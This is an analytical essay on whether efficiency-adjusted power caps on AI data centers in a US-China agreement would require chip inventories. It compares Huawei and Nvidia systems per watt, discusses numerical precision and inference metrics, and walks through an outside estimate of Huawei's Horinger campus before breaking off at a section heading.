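# Whether efficiency-adjusted power caps on AI data centers require an inventory of chips

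## What a power cap measures and what it leaves out

A power cap is a limit, in megawatts (MW), on the electricity that AI data centers may draw. Two rival states might agree on one to hold back the most capable AI systems, because training and running them takes very large numbers of specialised chips that use a great deal of electricity. But the same cap can allow different amounts of computing if the two states use different hardware. Suppose two data centers each draw 100 MW. One runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, and the other on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which do less computing per watt. Suppose they do half as much. Both data centers comply with a 100 MW cap, but the Nvidia one can do twice the work.

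*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. Equal megawatt limits would leave it in roughly that position for as long as the efficiency gap lasted. The natural fix is an efficiency-adjusted power cap, which sets each party's megawatt limit according to the efficiency of its chips so that both have equal computing capacity, meaning the rate at which their installed chips could compute. In the example, the Ascend side would get 200 MW.

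### From megawatts to computing capacity

A data center uses some of its electricity for cooling and other building loads, and the rest, called IT power, runs the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total power divided by IT power, so it cannot fall below 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters, cites a US average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023 and 1.43 for data centers of all kinds. A 100 MW site would have about 88 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.14 and about 70 MW at 1.43. A meter on the grid connection therefore leaves some uncertainty about IT power, but IT power cannot exceed the meter reading.

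Comparing different chips also requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines one H100e as 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. The draft also expresses this as a "total processing performance" of 15,824, which is 989 multiplied by the bit length, 16. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from looking faster merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

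Performance per watt is the computing rate divided by the power drawn. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW, which is 1 H100e per kilowatt. At that rate, the Nvidia building in the example would have about 100,000 H100e if it held H100s, and the Ascend building would have about 50,000.

Real facilities may hold several chip models at once. Say that model 1 draws P₁ kilowatts and delivers e₁ H100e per kilowatt, model 2 draws P₂ and delivers e₂, and so on. The capacity of the whole is

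C = P₁e₁ + P₂e₂ + …

Write P for total IT power, and s₁ = P₁/P, s₂ = P₂/P and so on for the share of it that goes to each model. These shares are the chip mix. Taking P out of the sum gives

C = P × ē, where ē = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …

Here ē is the average efficiency of the installed chips, weighted by power because a plain average over chips can give the wrong total. For example, a data center might have 10,000 chips that each draw 1 kW and deliver 1 H100e, and 10,000 older chips that each draw 0.5 kW and deliver 0.1 H100e. The plain average is 0.6 H100e per kilowatt, which implies 9,000 H100e at 15 MW of IT power. The true total is 11,000 H100e. The newer chips draw two thirds of the power, so the power-weighted average is higher, at about 0.73.

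An electricity meter measures P but not ē. Consider a site with 80 MW of IT power and two kinds of chip, one at 1 H100e per kilowatt and the other at 0.5. If the better chips use a quarter of the power, the site has 50,000 H100e. If they use three quarters, it has 70,000. The meter reads 80 MW in both cases, and would still read 80 MW as the operator swapped one kind for the other. The meter alone shows only that the capacity is between 40,000 and 80,000 H100e.

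Operators have every reason to make such swaps. Many AI data centers already run up against the limits of their power supply, according to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a paper on the energy that AI models use when they answer requests. It makes the point that throughput per watt is the same thing as work per unit of energy, as one sees by cancelling the time from both:

(work / time) ÷ (energy / time) = work / energy

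An operator who cannot get more power can still get more work out of each joule, which is why the paper calls throughput per watt a critical metric. A treaty would put every operator in this position. Once P is fixed, they can grow only by raising ē, which the meter does not measure.

The same identity shows the effect of a wrong correction. Suppose the treaty aims at a capacity C* for each party and applies an efficiency factor f, the number by which it multiplies megawatts to get computing capacity. Each party's power limit is then C*/f, and the capacity it can install is that limit times its true ē, or C* × ē/f. If a party persuades the other side that its chips deliver 0.5 H100e per kilowatt, and installs chips that deliver 1, it ends up with double the agreed capacity while staying within its power limit. Each party therefore gains if the other side underestimates its hardware's efficiency.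 One advantage of an unadjusted cap is that it doesn't create this incentive.

Capacity is what the chips could do, so P has to be the power they draw at full load. A reading taken when they are lightly used will be too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compared peak with average power for machines where both figures were available and found that they differed by a factor of 1.5 on average. A cap on the power drawn also limits how hard chips run more directly than it limits how many a party owns. A party could install more chips than the cap allows it to run at full speed and leave some idle, ready to use if the treaty fails.

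### Capacity is not operations

A treaty might limit how fast a party's installed chips could compute, or it might limit how many operations they perform, for instance in training a single AI model. Rated chip performance is enough for the first kind of limit. Each chip model has a specification, so an inspector who knows the chip models and the power going to each can calculate ē. It doesn't matter whether the chips spend the year training an AI model, serving customers or sitting idle.

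Operations are harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how one might get from power readings to a count of operations over some period. One multiplies the power drawn at each moment by the efficiency at that moment, and adds up the results:

operations = ∫ P(t) × (operations per second per watt at time t) dt

This resembles the capacity identity with time added, but the second term varies from hour to hour, whereas in the identity it is a property of the hardware and stays fixed until somebody changes the chips. A chip uses power for the operations themselves, for moving data to and from memory, and through leakage that occurs whatever the task, and the proportions depend on the task. Cooling and wear also affect the term. When the clock speed goes up, computing speed rises in proportion but power use rises faster, which suggests that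 an operator under a power cap could slow the chips a little and get more operations per joule than the specification implies.

Utilization, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a task uses, is another problem. Baker and colleagues put the range at from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the programming. They conclude that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even from physical measurements of the chip. At best, they think, a power trace might yield several possible operation counts, such as one if the chip was training a model and another if it was answering requests.

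Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They argue that reasonably accurate measurements of the energy reaching a data center should allow a fair estimate of the operations performed there, though coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The two views are closer than they look. A rough conversion works tolerably when everyone's chips have similar efficiency, and an error of some tens of percent may then not matter for a treaty meant to catch gross cheating. But if one party's chips do half as much computation per watt as the other's, the conversion rate is itself in dispute, and the method works badly.

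Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check that a party has declared all the computing it did. Electricity meters can serve in each, but only alongside knowledge of which chips are drawing the power. The first method compares declared operations with the hours that chips were active, which requires the chip's theoretical speed. The second converts power to operations, which requires the chip's efficiency. The third matches patterns of power use against those expected from a declared task, and the expected pattern depends on the hardware that runs it.

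An efficiency-adjusted power cap limits capacity, so ē can come from specifications instead of live measurement. This avoids the worst of the difficulty, and the case for the cap should be judged on this easier version of the problem.

### What can be seen from outside

The main reason to write a treaty in megawatts, even though they are an imperfect measure of computing, is that a large electrical load is hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, and removing 10 MW of heat takes equipment that a satellite can photograph. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100e fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A row of cooling towers stands out beside a building that small, since in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres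 or less have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report a test of the idea by Joshua Clymer, who built an image classifier for data centers. It detected every facility in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, this is a single open study with very few small sites. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Still, smaller sites do seem harder to detect, since at 1 MW the cooling looks like that of a hotel or a supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits into a shipping container.

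Wasil and colleagues class remote sensing, such as by satellite, among "national technical means", an arms control term for methods that a state can use without the consent of the state it is watching. They also include energy monitoring, reasoning that a state might obtain grid data by espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten say that monitoring electricity records requires the utility's cooperation. This seems the more realistic assumption for a treaty that has to produce evidence both sides accept.

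Even where observation from outside works best, it can miss data centers. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade it, including building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water or placing the data center inside a power plant. A large, steady power load may also come from something other than AI. The 137 identified cryptocurrency mines in the United States account for an estimated 10,275 MW, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI.

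Still, with patience and good pictures, an outsider can make a fair estimate of a large site's total power. A more precise measurement requires access to the site. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard electricity meters can cover an entire data center, but the reading then includes cooling, ordinary processors and networking gear, which someone has to subtract. Measuring individual AI chips precisely may mean redesigning servers so that a sensor sits between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. Inspectors might also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. So even measuring P to the standard a treaty would need probably takes some cooperation. Learning the chip mix takes much more, because the walls and the cooling plant look much the same whichever company made the chips. To learn ē directly, someone has to inspect the chips or trust a document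 written by someone who did.

### The units that existing proposals use

AI treaty proposals that set a numerical threshold have mostly based it on computing rather than power. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, some of them complete agreements and others studies of verification. Four set a numerical threshold, and all four state it in operations (FLOP), operations per second or a number of H100s. Five of the eight include monitoring power consumption among the ways to find hidden facilities.

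Limits on total training operations range from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, through 10²⁵ in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, to 10²⁷ in proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre. These limits can't be converted to megawatts, because a small facility can reach any total if it runs long enough. The table below converts the limits on computing rate, first at 1 H100e per kilowatt and then for chips half as efficient, counting all operations at the H100's 16-bit speed.

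| Proposal | Kind of threshold | Computing rate | H100e | MW at 1 H100e per kW | MW at 0.5 H100e per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Prohibition | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | about 101,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Prohibition | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | about 10,100 | 10 | 20 |
| Aguirre | Licence | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | about 1,010 | 1 | 2 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | about 101 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
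| MIRI's draft | Monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

Only the two prohibitions are set at sizes where satellites can reliably find data centers. The licensing and monitoring thresholds are far lower, with MIRI's corresponding to about 16 kW. A power cap therefore suits a treaty covering very large sites or national totals much better than one covering every cluster.

Aguirre's proposal also shows how a limit on computing capacity interacts with a limit on training compute. A facility running at the maximum permitted rate of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP at full theoretical speed. It would take about twice as long at the 50 percent utilization that Baker and colleagues call common in training. The capacity limit therefore slows training but does not by itself prohibit any particular model.

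None of these thresholds is an efficiency-adjusted power cap, and we found no published proposal for one, so the analysis below examines a hypothetical design. Diplomatic talks have not addressed such a cap either. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US-China talks of autumn 2026 covered a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the principle that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI.

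### The claim to be tested

The case against the adjusted cap has two steps. First, the parties to a treaty need ē to correct a megawatt limit for differences in chip efficiency. Second, they can learn ē only through chip inventory verification, which means checking the number, model and location of each party's chips against its declaration, usually with access to the building. If both steps hold, the parties have to count the chips anyway, and they could add up the capacity directly without measuring power.

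The first step is hard to dispute because it follows from C = P × ē. The second is much less secure because ē is an average, and people routinely estimate averages without counting everything that goes into them.

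## Calculating the correction: Huawei CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia GB200 NVL72

Comparing two known machines shows how large the correction would be. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for networking. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, each Ascend chip has only a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, but Huawei's system has five times as many chips. It also uses more electricity, which Patel, Nishball and Xie think matters little in China, where power is abundant and advanced chips are scarce.

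The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which reports on that analysis. A petaflop here means 10¹⁵ operations per second on numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit computing rate | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.67 |
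| Memory capacity | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| System power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

### Deriving the gap per watt

The computing rates follow from the chips. An Ascend 910C does 0.78 petaflops, and 384 of them do 300. A Blackwell chip in the NVL72 does 2.5, and 72 of them do 180. Dividing by power gives the performance per watt of each system:

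CloudMatrix: 300 / 559 = 0.54 petaflops per kW

NVL72: 180 / 145 = 1.24 petaflops per kW

Gap: 1.24 / 0.54 = 2.3

The performance gap between single chips is larger, at 2.5 / 0.78 = 3.2. But CloudMatrix draws 1.46 kW per chip and the NVL72 draws 2.01 kW. CloudMatrix therefore uses 0.72 times as much power per chip, and the performance gap per watt is again 3.2 × 0.72 = 2.3. A negotiator who mistook the gap between chips for the gap per watt would ask for far too many megawatts.

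Under a power cap of 100 MW of IT power, a party could run 179 CloudMatrix systems or 690 NVL72 systems. The CloudMatrix systems would provide 54 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), or about 54,000 H100e, while the NVL72 systems would provide 124 exaflops, or about 125,000 H100e. Reaching 124 exaflops with CloudMatrix would take 414 systems, which draw 231 MW.

The figures of 559 kW for the CloudMatrix 384 and 145 kW for the GB200 NVL72 include networking and storage but not the building's cooling. The ratio of their power use per unit of computation would be the same at the grid connection only if the Ascend and Nvidia sites had the same power usage effectiveness (PUE). With a PUE of 1.43 at the Ascend sites and 1.14 at the Nvidia sites, the ratio would rise by a quarter, to 2.9.

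Even the 2.3 figure is somewhat uncertain. In the current version of their article, Patel and colleagues put CloudMatrix's power at 4.1 times the NVL72's, compared with 3.9 in Tom's Hardware, and give a 2.5-fold gap per operation. The different power estimate explains the change from 2.3 to 2.5, since 4.1 / 1.67 is 2.46. The article's subtitle gives 2.6, which would require a power ratio of about 4.3 at the same computing rates. That ratio matches neither power estimate, and the 2.6 may be left over from another revision.

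The chip ratings can also change the result. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses disclosures from Huawei to rate the 910C at 0.76 H100e, and puts Nvidia's B200, the Blackwell chip in the NVL72, at about 2.5. With these ratings and the same power figures, the gap is 2.4. These differences are small for technical estimates, but under a treaty they would change how much power each side could use. On a base of 100 MW, raising the correction from 2.3 to 2.6 would give the Ascend user another 29 MW, enough for about 50 more CloudMatrix systems with nearly 20,000 chips in total. Inspectors could settle this part of the argument by running the same test on one machine of each kind and metering the power.

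### Memory and the two kinds of work

Metering power would not determine which measure of performance to use. Besides doing arithmetic, AI chips have to store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic. CloudMatrix compares much better on memory than on arithmetic. It uses 3.9 times the power of the NVL72 and has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read from memory, so the gap per watt is 1.8. It has 3.6 times the memory capacity, so the gap there is only 1.08. The links that connect it to other systems have 5.3 times the bandwidth of the NVL72's, which puts Huawei ahead per watt, with a gap of 0.72.

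Which of these matters depends on the work. Inference, or running a trained model to answer requests, has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt together. In decode, they produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The research group Epoch AI explains that prefill does more computation for each byte moved, while decode repeatedly reads the weights and the stored context.

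A rough calculation shows that nearly all of the arithmetic circuits would sit idle if either system served a single request. Producing one token takes about two operations for each weight in use, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chips do about one operation for each byte they read. In the time CloudMatrix takes to read one byte, it could do 244 operations (300 petaflops divided by 1,229 TB/s), and the NVL72 could do 313.

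Operators reduce this problem by serving many requests together, so that the chips read each weight once for the whole batch. With a batch of b requests, they do about b operations per byte. Below a batch of 244, bandwidth limits both systems, and the gap in performance per watt is a factor of 1.8. Above 313, arithmetic limits both, and the gap is 2.3. Between those batch sizes, the gap rises from 1.8 to 2.3. This calculation leaves out the stored context, which is separate for each request and makes bandwidth matter more. Still, it shows why the efficiency ratio between the two systems can change over a few hours, depending on how many customers are using them.

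Training uses very large batches, so it is usually limited by arithmetic, like prefill. That makes 2.3 a better starting point than 1.8 for a treaty about training. Communication between chips also matters, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, and they can spend a good deal of time waiting for data from each other. Memory capacity determines how large a model fits on a given number of chips and how many users' contexts fit beside it. A party that mostly wanted to serve long conversations or long-running AI agents might care a great deal about memory capacity, and on that measure the Ascend user has almost no case for extra power.

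### Precision

Using shorter numbers moves the gap in the other direction. A chip with circuits for 8-bit numbers can usually do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, with some loss of accuracy. The H100 does 1.979 petaflops (1,979 trillion operations per second) at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit rate. Cottier and Bye rate a B200 at 2.5 H100e, which works out to about 4.95 petaflops at 8 bits, or 356 petaflops for an NVL72.

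The Ascend 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to Epoch AI. If it has to do such work at its 16-bit speed, CloudMatrix stays at 300 petaflops while the NVL72 doubles, and the gap per watt doubles with it, to 4.6. (The 8-bit integer is a separate format, which a chip may handle faster, so the parties would have to agree on the kind of number as well as its length.)

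At 4 bits the gap roughly doubles again. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9 petaflops for 4-bit numbers, or 648 petaflops for the 72 chips in an NVL72. If the 910C again runs at its 16-bit speed, the gap is a factor of 8.3. It could be as high as 9.3 if each chip in the NVL72 runs at four times its 16-bit rate, which would be 10 petaflops.

The table turns each measure into a power limit for the Ascend user, if the Nvidia user has 100 MW.

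| What the parties count | Gap per watt | Ascend user's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth to other systems | 0.72 | 72 MW |
| Memory capacity | 1.08 | 108 MW |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 | 181 MW |
| 16-bit operations | 2.3 | 231 MW |
| 8-bit floating-point operations | 4.6 | about 460 MW |
| 4-bit floating-point operations | 8.3 | about 830 MW |

The largest limit is more than eleven times the smallest, even with no uncertainty about which chips either side has. Both sides could also object to the middle figure, 231 MW. At that limit, the Ascend user would match the Nvidia user on 16-bit arithmetic and have 1.3 times the memory bandwidth and 2.1 times the memory, but only half the speed on 8-bit work and little more than a quarter of the speed on 4-bit work.

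Any unit a treaty uses to compare chips involves a choice of numerical precision, even if the drafters don't notice it. Under the bit-length weighting in MIRI's draft, a B200 gets about the same score at 8 bits as at 16, so the gap to the 910C stays at a factor of 2.3. Epoch AI gets a similar result by a different method. It normally rates chips by their 8-bit speed as a fraction of the H100's, but for the 910C it compares 16-bit speeds, which gives 0.79 H100e if the chip does 0.78 petaflops. Comparing 8-bit speeds would give 0.39. Either convention is reasonable for a database, but in a treaty the choice between them would double or halve a country's power limit.

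The need for accuracy puts some limit on how short the numbers can get. If developers could not train good models with 8-bit numbers, the extra speed would be worth little for training, and the Chinese side would have a weak case for 4.6. But both companies are designing for shorter numbers. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, say that Huawei's updated plans favour low-precision formats, probably to match where the most advanced AI work is heading. A fixed unit can miss the resulting gains in speed. Nvidia's newer B300 does 13.5 petaflops at 4 bits, 50% more than the B200, but Cottier and Bye rate both chips at 2.5 H100e.

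### The chips of late 2026

The CloudMatrix comparison describes hardware from 2025. Huawei's main chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same computing silicon. Epoch AI lists both at 2 petaflops at 4 bits. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 GB of memory and reads it at 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT has 144 GB and 4 TB/s, and does 1 petaflop at 8 bits, about half the speed of an H100. A limit in operations per second would treat the two versions as the same chip, though the 950DT reads memory two and a half times as fast. The difference is due as much to shortage as to design, since high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China and Huawei seems to be using slower memory for prefill, where memory speed matters least.

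Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT at 4 bits and about 5 times as fast at 8 bits. Its memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s is 2 times that of the 950DT and 5 times that of the 950PR. Epoch AI compares the chips' performance but not their system power, so any figure per watt needs an assumption. If an Ascend system still draws 0.72 times as much power per chip as an Nvidia one, the B300's advantage per watt over the 950DT would be about 4.9 times at 4 bits, 3.6 times at 8 bits and 1.4 times on bandwidth. The true power ratio could easily be different, since the 950's two main dies are about 400 mm² each and the 910C's were about 665 mm².

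But the new chip, unlike the 910C, supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the gap at 8 bits is probably smaller than the factor of 4.6 for the older pair. A treaty that allowed the Ascend user 460 MW based on the older hardware would become too generous once Huawei's customers switched to the new chip.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could instead widen the gap. Rubin reads memory at 22 TB/s, and Epoch AI expects its successor, Rubin Ultra, to do 38 petaflops at 4 bits, only slightly more than Rubin itself. Nvidia claims that Rubin has 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If that were true of 16-bit arithmetic, 100 MW would support about 670 exaflops instead of 124, and an Ascend user with CloudMatrix systems would need roughly 1,250 MW to match it. This calculation is only an illustration, because a general performance claim may not hold at 16 bits.

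Nvidia's other claims give good reason for the caution. On a test that replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing software, Nvidia puts Rubin's throughput per megawatt at up to 30 times that of GB300 systems, which use the later version of Blackwell. The figure is for one AI model at an output speed of 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia also says the GB300 has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the older H200 with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. In another announcement, Nvidia counts "agents per megawatt" and says the GB300 runs 20 times as many as Hopper, the H200's generation.

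These are Nvidia's own marketing figures, and "up to" means they describe the best case. They would still be awkward for the American side in a negotiation. Nvidia promotes its chips as doing a lot of computing per megawatt, and under an adjusted cap, accepting its claims would entitle China to more power. American negotiators might have to explain why the claims of their own country's leading chipmaker should not count.

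### What the Inference Performance Index adds

Each gap in the table is based on a single specification, but real inference uses arithmetic, memory and the links between chips together, and the slowest of them at any moment limits the others. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which tries to account for this. The index estimates how much inference a chip can do on a given workload, using memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

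The index's results differ greatly from comparisons based on FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index gives the GB300, the version of the B300 in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on work by AI agents, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. In a follow-up, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales and finds that total capacity for running agents grew nearly twice as much as total 8-bit computing capacity.

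The most troublesome result for a treaty may be a smaller difference, between chips with the same silicon. The index gives each chip in a 72-chip GB300 rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, because fast links let a large group of chips share a model that would strain a small group. An inspector with a perfect list of chip models would still misjudge capacity by nearly a factor of two on this measure, unless the list also recorded how the operator had connected the chips. This could matter particularly for Huawei, which relies on very large groups of chips to make up for weak ones. Its next system is to connect 8,192 chips, though Epoch AI warns that distant chips will share congested links and that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the system will work.

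Inference capacity also depends on how fast each user is served. Nexithon Technologies reports MLCommons test results in which a Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second while serving 1,536 requests at once, but each user got only 32 tokens per second. When the same kind of system served five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second, and total output fell to about 800, roughly a sixtieth of the first figure. A treaty that used measured inference would therefore have to specify the speed per user at which capacity is measured.

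The choice of speed changes the ratio between competing chips too. SemiAnalysis measured tokens per second per megawatt for the GB300 racks and for the MI355X, a chip from the American company AMD, both running the model GLM 5.3. The GB300 was ahead by a factor of 1.8 at the setting with the highest total output and 1.3 at the setting with the lowest. Since the ratio between two American chips in a public test varies this much with the setting, a single ratio probably can't describe how Ascend and Nvidia chips compare in inference.

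Software has effects of similar size. Epoch AI cites a test in which each chip in a GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens per second with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed for each user. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia hardware. Chinese negotiators could fairly say that a correction factor calculated from specification sheets overstates what their chips can do. American negotiators would reply that the software can improve after the treaty has granted the megawatts, and that inspectors could not detect this by examining the chips.

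### Bargaining over the measure

The Ascend user, who gains from looking inefficient, would probably want to count 4-bit operations or use results from its own immature software. The Nvidia user would probably want to compare memory, where the machines are nearly equal. Neither would have to lie, because every figure in the table is defensible for some kind of work. They could agree on every specification and still be hundreds of megawatts apart.

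Arithmetic speed at a stated precision seems the best choice for a treaty meant to slow the training of the most capable models. Training depends mostly on it, and it doesn't change with the software or the number of customers. The Inference Performance Index better measures what a country could do with its chips once it has trained a model. But someone has to choose the index's workloads and revise them as AI changes, and each revision would reopen the treaty. Training and inference also overlap, because developers now do part of their training by having a model generate large amounts of text and rewarding the good answers, which makes memory bandwidth matter for training too.

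A complete inventory of chips would not end this dispute. The parties could know that a building holds 68,000 Ascend 910Cs and still disagree about whether each should count as 0.79 of an H100 or 0.39. A treaty that limited chips directly, in H100e, would require the same choice. Agreeing on a measure is difficult for any limit that tries to equalise different hardware, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer counting chips to metering power. Once the parties have agreed on a measure, they can work out a factor for each model of chip from one test machine. They then need to find out how much of each side's power goes to each model.

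## Estimating compute from outside: Huawei's data center at Horinger

Cottier and Bye tried to work out from outside which chips Huawei runs at its Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They used satellite images, Huawei's disclosures and estimates of its chip sales, and concluded in November 2026 that the campus had about 81,000 H100e in operation.

### From cooling towers to megawatts

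The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the images, the North zone's roofs have far fewer cooling towers than the others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts Nvidia's 72-chip rack at over 100 kW, while racks in other data centers commonly use about 10 kW, so a hall full of AI racks needs far more cooling than an ordinary one of the same size. Cottier and Bye therefore left out the North zone, whose buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings that looked complete, two in the West and two in the South.

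Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers get from cooling equipment to power. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The last step is a short formula:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

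The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. For the four buildings at Horinger, the formula gives 286 MW.

The model has done well where the researchers could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow in a permit implies about 212 MW. In other cases, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. But the researchers tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so it may do worse on a new site. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they applied the cooling-tower formula to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers and got an unrealistic 1.5 GW.

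Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were running. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves coloured ghost images. They found these at three of the four buildings and, at one of those three, what looked like water vapour above the cooling towers. Moving fans show that a building is in use, but not how many of its racks are full.

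The 286 MW figure is therefore too high to compare with the 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a database page that dates each stage of construction, puts the operating IT power at 170 MW. This estimate excludes the fourth building, which Epoch AI expects to open in December 2026, and multiplies the capacity of the other three by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area development zone. If the three operating buildings were full, they would have 170 / 0.76 = 224 MW of IT power and about 107,000 H100e. Nobody saw the empty racks in an image, and filling them might not change anything visible on the roof.

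### From megawatts to chips

The images don't identify any chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that ordinary optical satellites can photograph only the outside of a building, not the racks or processors inside. It recommends using satellite images to follow construction and roughly estimate capacity. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whom it cites, argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips, and even power consumption, are hard to determine from such images.

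Cottier and Bye addressed this by identifying who owned the chips. Huawei owns those at Horinger and designs its own, and its documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers meant mainly for training and running large models. They assumed that a chip takes four months to get from sale to operation, so they matched each building's opening date with estimates of what Huawei was selling four months earlier. They estimated that the building that opened by June 2025 has a mix of Ascend 910C chips and older 910Bs, and that the others have only 910Cs.

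They then estimated how many of these chips would fill the racks and arrived at about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation. That is 1.5 kW of IT power per chip, close to the 1.46 kW per chip of a CloudMatrix system. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs add a small amount. The researchers think there is a 90 percent chance that the true total is between 36,000 and 141,000 H100e.

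| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Dense cooling on four buildings | Observed |
| IT power capacity | 286 MW | Modelled from the equipment |
| Buildings in operation | Three | Inferred from moving fans and other visible signs |
| Racks in use | 76 percent | Reported for the wider area, assumed for these buildings |
| Delay from sale to operation | Four months | Assumed |
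| Chip models | 910C and some 910B | Inferred from the owner and its estimated sales |
| Number of chips | About 113,000 | Calculated from the steps above |
| Performance of a 910C | 0.76 H100e | Huawei's disclosures |

As a check, Cottier and Bye compared their estimate with Huawei's total sales and found that Horinger would have needed about 11 percent of the available 910Cs. Huawei had therefore sold enough chips for the estimate to be possible, but it had also sold enough for a site with half or twice as many.

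The four-month delay matters little for the buildings already open, because the total would rise by only a few percent if all 8,000 of the 910Bs were really 910Cs. It matters more when a company is switching chip generations. The fourth building is due to open in December 2026, and the researchers assume that it will hold only 910Cs, although Huawei's main chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950. If the delay is shorter, the building could hold some 950s.

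Epoch AI's projection for a fifth building, due in early 2028, shows how much a new chip model can change the conversion from power to compute. The building would add 135 MW and about 37,000 H100e, or 0.27 H100e per kilowatt, compared with 0.48 in the buildings now operating. Applying the current ratio to the extra 135 MW would give about 64,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects 950s there because of reports about Huawei's plans, and could not have learned this from the cooling equipment.

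### The same power with other chips

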